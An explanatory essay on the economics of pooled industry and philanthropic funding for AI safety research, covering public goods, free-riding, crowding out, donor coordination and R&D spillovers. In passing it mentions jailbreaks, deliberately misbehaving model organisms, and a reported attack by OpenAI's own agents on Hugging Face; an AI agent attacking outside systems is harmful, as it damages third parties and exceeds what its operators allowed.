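# Free-riding and timing in pooled industry funding for shared AI safety research

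## What a pooled safety research fund is and what it buys

In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with several philanthropies, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. The companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, said in *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* that the money would support independent researchers at universities, institutes and startups, mainly to develop new ways to test powerful AI models for dangerous capabilities.

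In a pooled fund, several contributors put in money and one administrator spends it on research that none of them owns alone. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, administered the AI Safety Fund. The fund's advisory committee included independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grant-making experience, so the companies kept a say in the spending but gave up sole control of it. Car insurers do something similar by jointly funding an institute that develops safety technology and rates vehicles for crashworthiness (Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). The difficulty with all such funds is that a company can use the results whether or not it has paid for them.

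A company has other ways to support safety research. It can employ its own researchers, and then it picks the questions, sees the answers first and decides whether to publish. It can make a bilateral grant, paying one outside team directly. The findings may be as open as those of a pooled fund, but the company alone decides the amount and the topic, and it gets any credit. It can also join an information-sharing agreement, under which members tell one another what they already know, whereas a pooled fund pays for new research. In March 2025 the Forum reported, in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, that all its member firms had signed such an agreement.

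### Who can use the results

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one party's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep out those who do not pay. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) gives an example of each combination. An oil reserve is a private good, both rival and excludable. Ocean fish stocks are rival but not excludable. A club good, such as a satellite network or an academic journal, is excludable but not rival. A public good is neither rival nor excludable, and the standard example is a stable climate.

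Research is rarely labeled as one of these types, and much of it produces spillovers, which are benefits to firms that did not pay for it. Trout, who works at an AI insurance company, reports that economists consistently find more spillovers from intangible assets, such as algorithms, than from other kinds. AI safety research is almost entirely intangible, and it also tends to have large upfront costs. A firm has little reason to pay those costs again if its rivals use the results for free.

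Published evaluation methods come close to a pure public good. An evaluation tests whether a model has some dangerous property, such as the ability to help design a biological weapon or copy itself onto a new server. Once a method is published, a rival company, a regulator or a student can apply it, and one laboratory's use doesn't limit another's. An unreleased model is still excludable, however, because outsiders can examine it only if its owner gives them access.

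Interpretability tools are harder to classify. They translate a model's internal numbers into concepts a person can follow, which might one day show whether the model is deceiving its users. A company can keep such a tool to itself for a while. The tool is then excludable but still not rival, since a second user would take nothing from the first. This makes it something like a club good with a single member. Blomquist and colleagues expect such secrecy to be temporary, because the knowledge ends up influencing practice across a field where open papers and open code have been normal. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) add in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that interpretability research is relatively unproblematic to publish and does not require the largest models, so academics can do it. Both features make it plausible for a pooled fund to buy.

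Threat data that companies share only with one another is a club good, because all members can use a warning at once and non-members do not see it. The Forum's agreement covers vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards), threats, and capabilities of concern, according to its page *FMF Information-Sharing*. Excluding outsiders prevents free-riding, but it also has a security purpose, since a public description of a working jailbreak would help attackers. Some of the benefit still reaches non-members. When a member repairs a flaw after another member's warning, its users are safer even though they never saw the warning. The same organisation can supply both public goods and club goods. In testimony for a June 2026 hearing, Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, said that it publishes safety practices on its website and also runs a private channel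 for members' vulnerabilities and threat intelligence.

Some training methods make a product sell better. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training shifts the model towards the answers they prefer. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but companies have refined it extensively because it also made chatbots far more helpful. The published method is a public good by the definition above, since anyone can read and use it. Companies will still fund work on it without charity or a pool, because each one improves its own product enough to justify the expense.

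### What companies will pay for on their own

The case of RLHF suggests that whether research is underfunded depends not only on its openness but also on how much of the benefit returns to the company that pays for it. Delaney and colleagues tried to map this by collecting 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, then asking which topics the companies had reason to study because of reputation, regulation or usefulness to their products.

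Of the papers, 39% were about making better use of human feedback, 24% interpretability, 13% robustness (reliable behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs) and 11% evaluations. One paper covered "model organisms", which are small models that researchers deliberately build to misbehave so that they can study the fault. No papers covered the safety of many AI systems interacting.

The commercial reasons fit the pattern fairly well. Human feedback prevents embarrassing outputs and improves the product, while building a model organism does neither and may alarm the public, invite regulation, or provide evidence in court that the company knew about a danger. When several firms' systems interact and something goes wrong, it may be unclear who is to blame, so no single firm has much reason to study the problem. Delaney and colleagues expected research on model organisms and on interacting systems,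 along with attempts to build AI on fundamentally safer principles than today's, to progress slowly without money from governments, philanthropists or academia.

The count has limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. It leaves out unpublished work, an omission that matters most for robustness, where publishing a defence can help an attacker. For technical reasons, it also missed several DeepMind papers on interacting systems. Anthropic alone wrote 12 of the interpretability papers, which may reflect that company's history more than any general incentive. The data end in July 2024, so the percentages are out of date, though the reasoning about incentives has probably aged better.

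Trout reaches a related conclusion by considering who is harmed. When a chatbot invents a company policy, the customer suffers, complains and may leave, so a firm that fixes such "hallucinations" gains an advantage over its competitors. Firms get no such feedback before a rare catastrophe that mainly harms third parties. Trout therefore expects competition to lead firms to fund everyday reliability and neglect extreme risks. Part of his evidence is a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority; fewer of them chose "much more" when the examples included frequent, smaller harms such as biased decisions. The survey measured opinions rather than spending, so it supports the claim only loosely.

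*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues instead that company research focuses too much on theoretical risks and neglects harms from products already on sale, citing lawsuits against the chatbot company Character.ai over teenagers who harmed themselves. Research on distant catastrophes and research on addictive products can both be neglected for the same reason. A company has little commercial reason to fund research that wins it no customers, and even less to fund research that could drive customers away.

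If a pool pays for work that companies would have done anyway, they may spend less of their own money on it (economists call this crowding out), and little extra research results. This is a possible problem for the AI Safety Fund, which focuses mainly on evaluations and on deliberately probing models for weaknesses, because regulators already gave companies reason to develop tests. Delaney and colleagues offer the counter-argument that a company gains from a test that looks rigorous and is easy to pass. Hiring an outsider to write the test helps only in part, because the outsider wants to be hired again. With a pool and an independent administrator, no single company chooses who writes the test. The companies would still share an interest in lenient tests, so it matters who sits on the advisory committee.

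### Where the label "public good" fits badly

The main problem is that safety research and capability research overlap. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of interpretability, which may improve oversight of a model and also help someone build a more powerful one. Contributors to a textbook public good lose nothing when others use it, but a company whose contribution improves a rival's product may lose customers, and a government may fear helping a strategic competitor. The overlap also lets companies present ordinary product development as safety work, which critics call safety-washing, and this makes it harder to tell how much a contributor has really given.

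Unlike the outputs, the inputs to research, such as skilled researchers and computing power, are both rival and excludable. Using a grant to hire a scientist takes her away from some other project. Therefore, if the people who can do the work are already fully occupied, a pool produces less new research than one would expect from its budget.

Another objection is moral. A few companies build the most advanced systems, and it is reasonable to hold them responsible for making those systems safe. Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling safety a good that all humanity should provide could make that responsibility less clear. They also see a risk that companies will do less themselves, because a company that must pay for every advance and then share it has less reason to make one.

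Finally, how contributions combine depends on the problem. For some problems, the total effort counts. For others, one breakthrough is enough, and a pool can concentrate money on the most promising attempt. But some risks depend on the least careful developer, just as one country's poor disease control can endanger the rest. Even if a pooled fund pays for an excellent safety method and publishes it, the risk from a developer that ignores the method does not change.

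### Four companies and one pool

A numerical example makes the incentives easier to see. Four companies each decide whether to put $10 million into a pool. Every dollar in the pool buys research worth $0.40 to each company, so $1.60 to the four together, and a further $3 to everyone else. The figures are invented, and for now they leave out any loss that a company suffers when the research strengthens a competitor. One company's result depends on its own choice and on how many of the other three pay:

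| Other companies that pay | Net result if it pays | Net result if it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| None | –$6m | $0 |
| One | –$2m | $4m |
| Two | $2m | $8m |
| Three | $6m | $12m |

If all four companies pay, the pool holds $40 million, and each company receives $16 million in benefits and nets $6 million after its own payment. If one holds back while the other three pay, the pool holds $30 million, and the company that held back receives $12 million in benefits without paying. However many others pay, a company is $6 million better off holding back, because its own $10 million brings it only $4 million in benefits. If all four reason this way, the pool is empty and each nets nothing, although each could have netted $6 million.

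The firm-to-group gap is the difference between what is best for one company and what is best for the contributing companies together. In the example, one company does best by paying nothing, while the four together do best when all pay in full and share a net gain of $24 million. Each dollar contributed is worth $0.40 to the company that pays it and $1.60 to the four companies combined.

The group-to-public gap is the difference between what is best for the contributing companies together and what is best for everyone. Here, each dollar contributed returns $1.60 to the companies together and $4.60 to everyone. At $10 million each, there is no conflict, since the companies as a group and the public both want every company to pay. The gap appears as the pool grows and the best projects run out. Suppose each further dollar does less good, and the benefit shrinks in the same proportion for everybody.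 The companies together would want to stop once the benefit had fallen to 62.5% of its starting level, where a dollar returns them just a dollar. For everyone, further spending would remain worthwhile until the benefit had fallen to about 22%.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses similar yardsticks in a formal model of one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The provider chooses how much to spend on safety training and negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms then add safety training of their own and compete for customers. The paper compares this spending with the levels that would maximise industry profit and economic welfare in the market. The provider may spend less than either level because its training benefits every firm but the fees do not fully repay it. Each firm's own training benefits only that firm, and the firms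 generally spend more than the level that is best for industry profit. The firm-to-group gap can therefore reverse when a company keeps the benefit of its safety work. The model covers lower-impact errors, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, but not catastrophic risks.

For harms that fall outside the market, the group-to-public gap is probably the larger worry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may have too little reason to pay for research that would reduce them. Suppose the project in the example returned only $0.20 to each company for every dollar spent, and still $3 to everyone else. The four companies together would get back $0.80 per dollar, so they would turn the project down even if they trusted one another completely. The world would lose a net $2.80 for every dollar they didn't spend.

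## Free-riding among donors

Charitable foundations have reason to pay too little into a research pool, even though they do not lose customers when others use the results. The best projects run out as the pool grows, so each donor has to decide when to stop giving.

### Why separate decisions buy too little

Suppose two identical foundations want the same line of safety research. The first dollar in the pool is worth $1.50 to each of them, and the value of another dollar to each falls by 5 cents with every $1 million the pool takes in. A foundation adds money only while another dollar brings it more than a dollar of benefit, so both stop when the pool holds $10 million, no matter who contributed it. Another dollar would then be worth $1 to each foundation, or $2 to the pair. Their combined benefit from another dollar doesn't fall to $1 until the pool holds $20 million, so by stopping at $10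 million they miss a net gain of $5 million.

In symbols, let *G* be the total in the pool and let *b*₁(*G*) and *b*₂(*G*) be the benefit that each foundation gets from one more dollar. A foundation that acts alone gives until

*b*₁(*G*) = 1,

because the dollar costs it a dollar. The best total for the two together satisfies

*b*₁(*G*) + *b*₂(*G*) = 1.

The sum of the benefits is still above 1 at the first total, and benefits shrink as the pool grows, so the second total must be larger. Economists call the second equation the Samuelson condition, after Paul Samuelson, who published the general theory in 1954. The lecture notes *Public Goods and Private Goods* derive it for two people, Cecil and Dorothy, who share a flat. The flat is the right size when the amounts each would give up for a little more space add up to the cost of that space.

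Adding donors does not raise total funding in this example. With four identical foundations, the best total rises to $25 million because four parties benefit from every dollar, but each foundation still stops giving once the total reaches $10 million. The rule also doesn't determine how the foundations split that total. With two foundations, each could pay $5 million or one could pay all $10 million, and in either case neither would want to change its gift.

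### Who pays when the stakes differ

If the first dollar is worth only $1.20 to the second foundation, that foundation would give $4 million as the only donor. But the first foundation still wants $10 million in the pool, and once that money is there, the second has no reason to add any. The first foundation therefore pays the whole cost and receives about 57% of the benefit.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that the party with the largest stake buys the amount of a shared good that suits it, and everyone with a smaller stake receives the same amount free. In a later summary, *Collective Action* (2008), he called this the "exploitation of the great by the small".

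*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) applies the idea to military alliances, using two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. In the simplest version, Little Atlantis spends nothing on defence. When the model also assumes that each further dollar of military spending is a greater sacrifice as other spending shrinks, Little Atlantis pays something, but still less than its share. To see why, suppose that Big Atlantis has twice the population and pays exactly twice as much. It values another unit of defence twice as highly as Little Atlantis does, but the unit costs both countries the same, so Big Atlantis will want to spend more or Little Atlantis will want to spend less.

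Their figures for NATO in 1964 fit this only roughly. The United States, by far the largest economy, spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, and Luxembourg, the smallest, spent 1.7%. But Portugal, with the second-smallest economy, had the second-highest share at 7.7%, and Turkey spent a larger share than Germany. Across the 14 countries in the table, the rank correlation between size of economy and defence share is about 0.5. An article in E-International Relations questions the measure, because a country's ranking depends on whether one adjusts for local prices, and because equal shares of income mean different sacrifices in rich and poor countries.

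The theory also has an exception for what people regard as emergencies. A country that receives free protection from an ally normally spends part of the saving on something else. In an all-out war it may spend none of it elsewhere, and then the burden does not shift. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while its American ally grew stronger. Donors who thought the danger from AI was comparably urgent might likewise keep up their giving when others made large gifts.

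Olson also concluded that small groups find it easier to act on a common interest. Two large firms each get half the benefit, and each notices what the other does, so they can bargain their way to the best outcome for both. Each member's share shrinks as the group grows, to a tenth with ten identical members and a millionth with a million. On this view, a pool with a handful of companies is a favourable case. However, the argument assumes that members divide a fixed benefit. Published research is not divided that way, and in the example above a foundation's own incentive was the same with two members as with four. Oliver, in *Paradox of Group Size*, adds that larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors. In the United States, very large constituencies, such as women or Black Americans, have produced much bigger movements than small ones, such as Armenian Americans. Group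 size probably matters less because it changes individual incentives than because bargaining gets harder with every additional party.

### When one gift replaces another

The examples so far ignored how much money each donor has. In models that include it, a small transfer of income from one contributor to another does not change the total in the pool. Warr first proved this in 1983, and *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) extended the result.

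Suppose donor A has $26 million and donor B has $24 million, and each wants total research funding to equal a third of its own money plus the other's gift. A then gives $6 million and B gives $4 million. A's money plus B's gift is $30 million, as is B's money plus A's gift, so both donors want the pool to hold $10 million, which it does. Each has $20 million left for other purposes.

If $2 million moves from A to B, A can cut its gift by $2 million and B can raise its gift by the same amount. The pool then still holds $10 million and both donors still have $20 million left. Each donor's money before giving, plus the other's gift, also still comes to $30 million, so neither wants to change its new gift. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) prove the general case in their review of the theory, *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, by adding up the contributors' budgets. The equilibrium total depends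 only on the contributors' combined income, so it doesn't matter which of them holds the money. They also assume that donors want more research as they grow richer, which ensures there is only one equilibrium.

A tax, like a transfer, does not raise the total. If a government takes $1 million from each donor and puts the $2 million into the pool, A cuts its gift to $5 million and B cuts its gift to $3 million, so the total stays at $10 million, an effect called complete crowding out.

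New money from outside does slightly better. Suppose a third party that would otherwise have spent nothing on this research adds $2 million. A and B each cut their gifts by $0.8 million, so the pool rises by only $0.4 million, to $10.4 million. The outside gift's additionality, the share of it that adds to total spending after everyone has adjusted, is 20%. That figure assumes that donors want a third of their resources to go to research, so it is not an estimate for any real fund.

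The result assumes that each donor takes the others' gifts as given, that a dollar buys the same amount of research whoever gives it, and that the transfer is smaller than the gift of the donor who loses money. If $8 million moves from B to A when B gives only $4 million, B stops giving, A gives a third of its $34 million, and the pool rises to $11.3 million. Concentrating money among fewer donors can therefore increase research. Faias and colleagues describe a case in which even the donors who lose money gain on balance, because the one remaining contributor buys much more of what they all want.

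Neutrality also depends on prices and information. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* finds that it fails if contributors take into account how their gifts change the relative prices of other goods. Barbieri and Malueg find that when donors have private information, crowding out can be less than, equal to, or more than one for one. Neither result predicts how much crowding out will occur in a given case, but both are reasons not to treat full crowding out as the normal outcome.

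Free-riding can persist when donors choose different topics. Cornes and Itaya (2004) show in *Models with Two or More Public Goods* that voluntary giving to several public goods typically produces the wrong mix as well as too small a total. Neutrality can also hold, meaning that moving money between donors leaves the total for each topic unchanged. Suppose one foundation funds only interpretability, a second funds both interpretability and evaluations, and a third funds only evaluations. If $1 million moves from the first to the third, the first gives less to interpretability and the third gives more to evaluations. The second then shifts $1 million of its own giving from evaluations to interpretability, and both totals return to where they began. A donor who earmarks a gift for one topic may therefore end up paying for another.

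This weakens but does not defeat a common argument for independent funding. ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* argues that donors should pay for work that industry leaves out, such as alignment theory, interpretability research on small models, and training for newcomers. Companies cannot respond to a gift by cutting their spending on a topic they don't fund, but other philanthropists can cut theirs. ARM Fund also raises money for this kind of work, and the count by Delaney and colleagues suggests that companies were not neglecting interpretability as a whole.

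Crowding out could become a larger issue if philanthropy grows. Alexander Berger, who heads the funder Coefficient Giving, projects that AI wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Safety research would receive only part of that. Stan also reports that Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research through a $36 million grant, and that OpenAI turned to Redwood for help investigating its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. A philanthropic funder had thus paid for expertise that a company later needed. How much the grant added depends on whether OpenAI would otherwise have paid for such a group itself.

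### Donors who value the act of giving

Crowding out is complete only if donors care solely about the total given. Many people also care about their own contribution. The economist James Andreoni called this motive a "warm glow" and built it into a model in 1989, partly to explain patterns in charitable giving that the older theory could not. In that model, another person's dollar is not a perfect substitute for one's own, because it funds the research without providing the satisfaction of having given.

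In the example of the two identical foundations, an outsider's $3 million would add nothing without a warm glow, because the foundations would cut their own gifts until the pool was back at $10 million. Suppose instead that each foundation also gets 50 cents' worth of satisfaction from the first dollar it gives, and that this falls by 5 cents with every further $1 million. Each then gives about $6.7 million. If the outsider adds $3 million, each foundation cuts its gift by $1 million, so the pool grows by a third of the outside money. The total is $14.3 million, compared with $10 million without a warm glow.

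Transfers between donors also stop being neutral. As Faias and colleagues report, Andreoni found that a transfer raises the total only if the donor who receives the money is more altruistic than the donor who loses it. In this model, altruism means caring about the total rather than about one's own gift.

A company may get credit with regulators, recruits and the public for money that carries its name. Like the warm glow an individual donor feels, this credit would give the company a reason to contribute that a rival's payment would not replace. It would also encourage the company to choose gifts that people notice over gifts that do the most good.

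### How people give in experiments

According to the political scientist Ostrom, Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis" because it implies that self-interested people give nothing unless the group is small or something compels them. Experimenters have tested this with real money, usually in a linear public goods game, in which every unit given has the same value however much the group has already collected.

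Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, ran a version with 44 undergraduates in Zurich, in groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens and could put any number into a common project and keep the rest. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, the same return as in the four-company example. A student therefore always earned more by keeping a token than by contributing it, yet if all four gave everything, each would finish with 32 tokens instead of 20.

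The students first chose a single contribution without knowing what the others would do. They then filled in a table stating how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. In each group, a random draw selected one member whose table would count, while the other three members' single contributions counted, so either decision could cost a student money. They played the game only once, so no one could gain by building a reputation.

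The single contributions averaged 6.7 tokens, or 33.5% of the endowment, which is far above zero and far below the best outcome for the group. The tables revealed very different kinds of people:

| Type | Students | What they did as the others gave more |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 22 (50%) | Gave more, though usually less than the others' average |
| Free-riders | 13 (about 30%) | Gave nothing at every level |
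| Hump-shaped | 6 (14%) | Gave more until the others averaged about 10 tokens, then gave less |
| Other patterns | 3 (about 7%) | No common pattern |

Only four students matched the others' average exactly at every level. About 12% of the conditional cooperators' entries were higher than what the others gave.

In almost all repeated public goods experiments, contributions decline over the rounds. Fischbacher and colleagues suggest that conditional cooperators give less in response to free-riders, even if no one becomes more selfish. For example, three students might each match the average that the rest of their group gave in the previous round, while a fourth never gives. If the three start at 10 tokens, each sees an average of 6.7 among the others, so they give 6.7 in the second round, 4.4 in the third and 3.0 in the fourth. Real conditional cooperators tend to give a little less than the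 others, so the decline should be faster. The explanation assumes that people's contribution tables stay the same over time. A questionnaire after the game produced almost identical tables, but it was hypothetical and took place in the same session.

Half of the students responded to other people's gifts by giving more, while the theory of crowding out predicts that they would give less. Warm glow does not explain this. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, both altruism and warm glow predict that a person in this game gives the same amount whatever the others do. Reciprocity seems to be a separate motive. But the game also removes the usual reason for crowding out, since another person's gift never makes one's own less useful. In a pool with a limited number of good projects, other people's gifts would encourage giving through reciprocity and discourage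 it through crowding out, and these results do not show which effect would be larger.

Inequality between members appears to make the problem worse. Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier (2012) cite a series of experiments in which groups reached the efficient outcome less often when their members valued the public good differently. This is consistent with Olson's theory, which predicts that a member with a large stake will buy some of the good but doesn't predict that the group will buy enough.

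Experiments in which students allocate 20 tokens are weak evidence of how companies with boards and budgets will behave. The experiments were also anonymous, whereas a few large contributors to a research pool know who has paid. Fischbacher and colleagues limit their pessimistic conclusion to anonymous interactions. A pool may therefore benefit from making contributions visible, because conditional cooperators can respond to a gift only if they learn of it.

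### Two donors and one gap

Large philanthropists have faced this problem and written about how they handle it. In December 2014, GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the best ones to donors, published *Donor coordination and the “giver's dilemma”*. It describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who would each fill a charity's whole funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob plans to do so, she can spend her money elsewhere. Bob has the same incentive, so both have reason to hide their plans and wait. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Philanthropic coordination* points out that both may give to their second-favourite charities instead, leaving the charity they both like best with nothing.

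GiveWell thought donors should ideally be honest with each other and split the funding evenly, but its real cases were more complicated. Good Ventures, a foundation that GiveWell advises, expected to give slightly more than all individual donors combined. It could have waited until the end of the year and topped up each charity to its target. An individual's gift to one charity would then have freed Good Ventures' money for another, so the individual's choice of charity would have made no difference. Good Ventures instead announced its grants before most individuals gave.

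A harder case involved the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats people for parasitic worms. GiveWell thought the charity could make good use of up to $6.3 million, while a donor planning to give it $1 million thought it could use up to $8.3 million. If GiveWell had counted the gift toward its own target, the charity would have ended up with $6.3 million and the donor would have added nothing. If the donor had kept quiet until GiveWell's other money had gone out, the charity would have received $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target at $6.8 million, halfway between the two outcomes, so the parties in effect negotiated a crowding-out rate of 50%. The case is unusually well documented, but it shows what one adviser considered fair and can't be used to estimate an average across donors.

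In a second post that month, GiveWell offered the same terms to anyone who disagreed with its limits and disclosed a gift. It would raise its target by half the gift when it allocated the money donors had left to its judgment. One long-standing donor was not much concerned about such offsets, noting that all gifts replace one another eventually. If a charity receives more than it can use this year, GiveWell is likely to recommend less for it next year, so a rule that prevents crowding out within one year may only postpone it.

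Hoffman, in *GiveWell*, criticised the arrangement, arguing that an organisation that recommends charities to the public has a conflict of interest if it also advises a large funder on grant sizes with that funder's interests in mind. An administrator who runs a pool and advises its biggest contributor would face the same conflict.

To compare the rules, suppose that a research project needs $10 million and that Alice is deciding whether to give $5 million. Bob has enough money to pay for the whole project. The effect of Alice's gift depends on the rule that Bob follows:

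| Bob's rule | Total if Alice gives $5m | Total if Alice gives nothing | What Alice's gift adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill whatever gap remains | $10m | $10m | $0 |
| Pay a fixed half | $10m | $5m | $5m |
| Fill the gap, but raise the target by half of Alice's gift | $12.5m | $10m | $2.5m |
| Match Alice, and otherwise give nothing | $10m | $0 | $10m |
| Offer a "match" of $5m that he would give anyway | $10m | $5m | $5m |

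If Bob fills any gap Alice leaves, the project is fully funded, but Alice has no reason to pay for it. Each dollar she gives only frees a dollar of Bob's for his second choice. If Bob instead pays a fixed half, Alice has a reason to contribute, because the project loses every dollar she withholds. This works only if Bob is willing to leave the project half-funded, even though he could fund the rest and would like to. If Alice knows that he will relent, the fixed share works no better than filling the gap.

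GiveWell's compromise protects half of Alice's influence, but in this case the last $2.5 million exceeds what Bob thinks the project can use. The compromise makes sense mainly when the donors disagree about the size of the gap. Michelle Hutchinson, commenting on GiveWell's first post, suggested that if donors share the same values, one could instead pay for the whole project while the other funded the best alternative they could find together, and it would hardly matter who paid for which.

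The foundations could split the cost in proportion to benefit instead of evenly. In the earlier example with unequal stakes, a $10 million pool was worth $12.5 million to one foundation and $9.5 million to the other, so their shares would be about $5.7 million and $4.3 million. But only the foundations know what the research is worth to them, and each could lower its share by understating that value.

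Matching looks like the strongest rule in the table, and theory gives it some support. Faias and colleagues report a result by Varian that two contributors can both gain if each subsidises the other's gifts. If the two identical foundations each pay half the cost of the other's contributions, a dollar of research costs the giver 50 cents, so each keeps giving until a further dollar is worth only 50 cents to it. That happens at $20 million, the best total for the pair.

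A matching offer has no such effect if the money would have gone to the project anyway. Alice may believe that her $5 million brings in another $5 million, when the project gains only her own. If Bob would have paid the full $10 million without her, her gift saves him $5 million and the project gains nothing. If his matching money would otherwise have gone to another good project, her gift adds her own $5 million but also diverts his from that project. Bob could make the match real with a binding promise to withhold his money unless Alice gives, but he would then have to withhold it even when that hurt the project.

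When Alice gives, the total is $10 million under four of the five rules, but her gift adds anywhere from nothing to its full amount, depending on the rule. The AI Safety Fund's opening total likewise doesn't show whether the philanthropic money added to what the companies would have given or replaced it.

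## How competition between contributors changes the problem

Unlike charitable foundations, AI companies sell competing products. If a pooled fund improves all of those products at once, competition may pass much of the gain to customers, leaving the companies with little in return for what they paid.

### Benefits that pass to customers

Suppose two companies sell access to equally good models, each answer costs either company 10 cents to produce, and customers always buy from the cheaper company. Competition pushes the price down to 10 cents. If shared research then makes checking answers cheaper and lowers both companies' cost to 9 cents, the price also falls to 9 cents and neither company earns more than before. Katz and Ordover (1990), in *R&D Cooperation and Competition*, treat this as the limiting case, in which customers take the whole gain and firms that must share their results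 have no reason to do the research. In practice, competition is usually weaker because products differ and customers don't switch over a cent, so companies keep part of what they save.

The competed-away share, *r*, is the fraction of a shared research benefit that contributors lose to customers by competing with each other. In the four-company example, a dollar in the pool was worth $0.40 to each company. With competition, each company keeps $0.40(1 − *r*), and the four together keep $1.60(1 − *r*). The amount they lose goes to customers, so the dollar's total benefit is still $4.60.

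| *r* | One company keeps, per dollar | Four companies keep, per dollar | Each company's net result if all pay $10m | Amount passed to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.40 | $1.60 | $6m | $0 |
| 0.25 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $2m | $16m |
| 0.375 | $0.25 | $1.00 | $0 | $24m |
| 0.5 | $0.20 | $0.80 | –$2m | $32m |
| 1 | $0 | $0 | –$10m | $64m |

The companies together break even when *r* is 0.375. Above that level, they lose money on research that the public wants funded. At 0.5, a $40 million pool returns $8 million to each company that paid $10 million, so each loses $2 million while everyone else gains $152 million.

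Suppose the four companies could sign a perfectly enforceable contract. When *r* is 0.25, the contract closes the firm-to-group gap because each company pays knowing that the others must, and the pool fills. When *r* is 0.5, the companies would not sign, because the contract lets them act as one, and a single owner of all four would not spend a dollar to get back 80 cents. Agreement among companies cannot close the group-to-public gap because the people who gain most are not parties to it.

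Even when the companies still want to pay, competition widens the gap between the amount of funding that is best for them jointly and the amount that is best for the public. Suppose each further dollar does less good than the last. With an *r* of 0.25, the companies would jointly stop funding when the benefit of another dollar fell to 83% of the first dollar's, instead of 62.5% when *r* is zero. For the public, funding would still be worthwhile until that benefit fell to about 22%, whatever the value of *r*.

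Outside money can make up the difference, and much less of it is needed if the companies act together. At an *r* of 0.5, the four companies would break even if a government or foundation added 25 cents to every dollar they paid, since their $40 million would then buy $50 million of research and return $40 million to them. If each company decided separately, the funder would have to add $4 to every dollar before any of them would pay.

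Nobody has measured *r* for AI safety research, and it probably varies a lot by topic. Katz and Ordover call research projects nonstrategic when the results do not alter how firms compete. Their examples are a safety device that affects only a firm's fixed costs and pollution controls that customers do not notice. A shared test for whether a model can help design a biological weapon looks similar, because it costs about the same however many customers a company has, and few customers choose a chatbot because of it. A method that reduces invented answers is different, because customers see the improvement and will expect it from every supplier. So *r* is likely to be highest for work that companies already have commercial reasons to do. For tests of rare dangers, *r* may be close to zero, but the $0.40 it applies to may be too.

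### When rivals do research together

Economists worked out much of this theory for research joint ventures, in which firms carry out or fund research together while still competing in the market. Katz and Ordover compare three rules for when to stop spending. A firm acting alone stops when another dollar of research no longer raises its profit. A group that decides jointly also counts the effect on the other members' profits. Society would also count the effect on customers. The firm-to-group gap is the difference between the first two rules, and the group-to-public gap comes from the effect on customers. The model leaves out people who are neither customers nor owners, so the group-to-public gap would be larger for research on catastrophic risks.

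Firms that decide jointly will spend more on research than they would separately if each firm's research helps the others, but less if it hurts them by taking their customers. In Katz and Ordover's model of a race to develop an invention, cooperation between two firms raises research only if γ + α is above zero. γ is the effect of a firm's spending on its rival's chance of success, as a fraction of the effect on its own chance. α is what a firm gains or loses when its rival wins, as a fraction of what it gains by winning itself. Suppose losing costs a firm 30% of what winning would earn, so α is –0.3. Cooperation then increases research if enough knowledge leaks that γ is 0.5, but if γ is only 0.2, the two firms would agree to cut back.

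d’Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, give the best-known version of the theory. Two firms first choose how much research to do. Then, knowing each other's costs, they choose how much to produce, always as competitors. Research lowers the cost of production, and a fraction β of each firm's cost reduction also reaches its rival for free. If firm 1 does *x*₁ of research and firm 2 does *x*₂, firm 1's cost per unit is

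*A* − *x*₁ − β*x*₂,

where *A* is the cost before any research. The spillover parameter β runs from 0, when nothing leaks, to 1, when each firm benefits from its rival's research as much as from its own.

If β is above 0.5, the firms do more research when they decide jointly than when they decide separately. When firm 2 does one more unit of research, its own cost falls by a dollar and firm 1's falls by β dollars. In this model, a firm's output rises by two-thirds of a unit for each dollar its own cost falls, and drops by one-third of a unit for each dollar its rival's cost falls. Firm 1's output therefore changes by (2β − 1)/3, which is positive only if β is above 0.5. Below that, the research mainly makes firm 2 a tougher competitor, so a pair deciding jointly would do less of it.

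To put numbers on this, suppose that the price is $200 minus total output, that a unit costs $100 to make before research, and that *x* of research costs 2*x*² dollars. The table gives the research that each firm does:

| Spillover β | Each firm decides alone | Firms decide research jointly | Best for firms and customers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11.4 | 7.2 | 18.3 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 26.1 |
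| 0.8 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 37.8 |

When β is 0.8, joint decisions raise research by about 60%, but only to about a third of the best level. The last column somewhat overstates the shortfall because it assumes that the firms' output is also at the level best for everyone. Still, every private arrangement in this model produces less research than is best for society.

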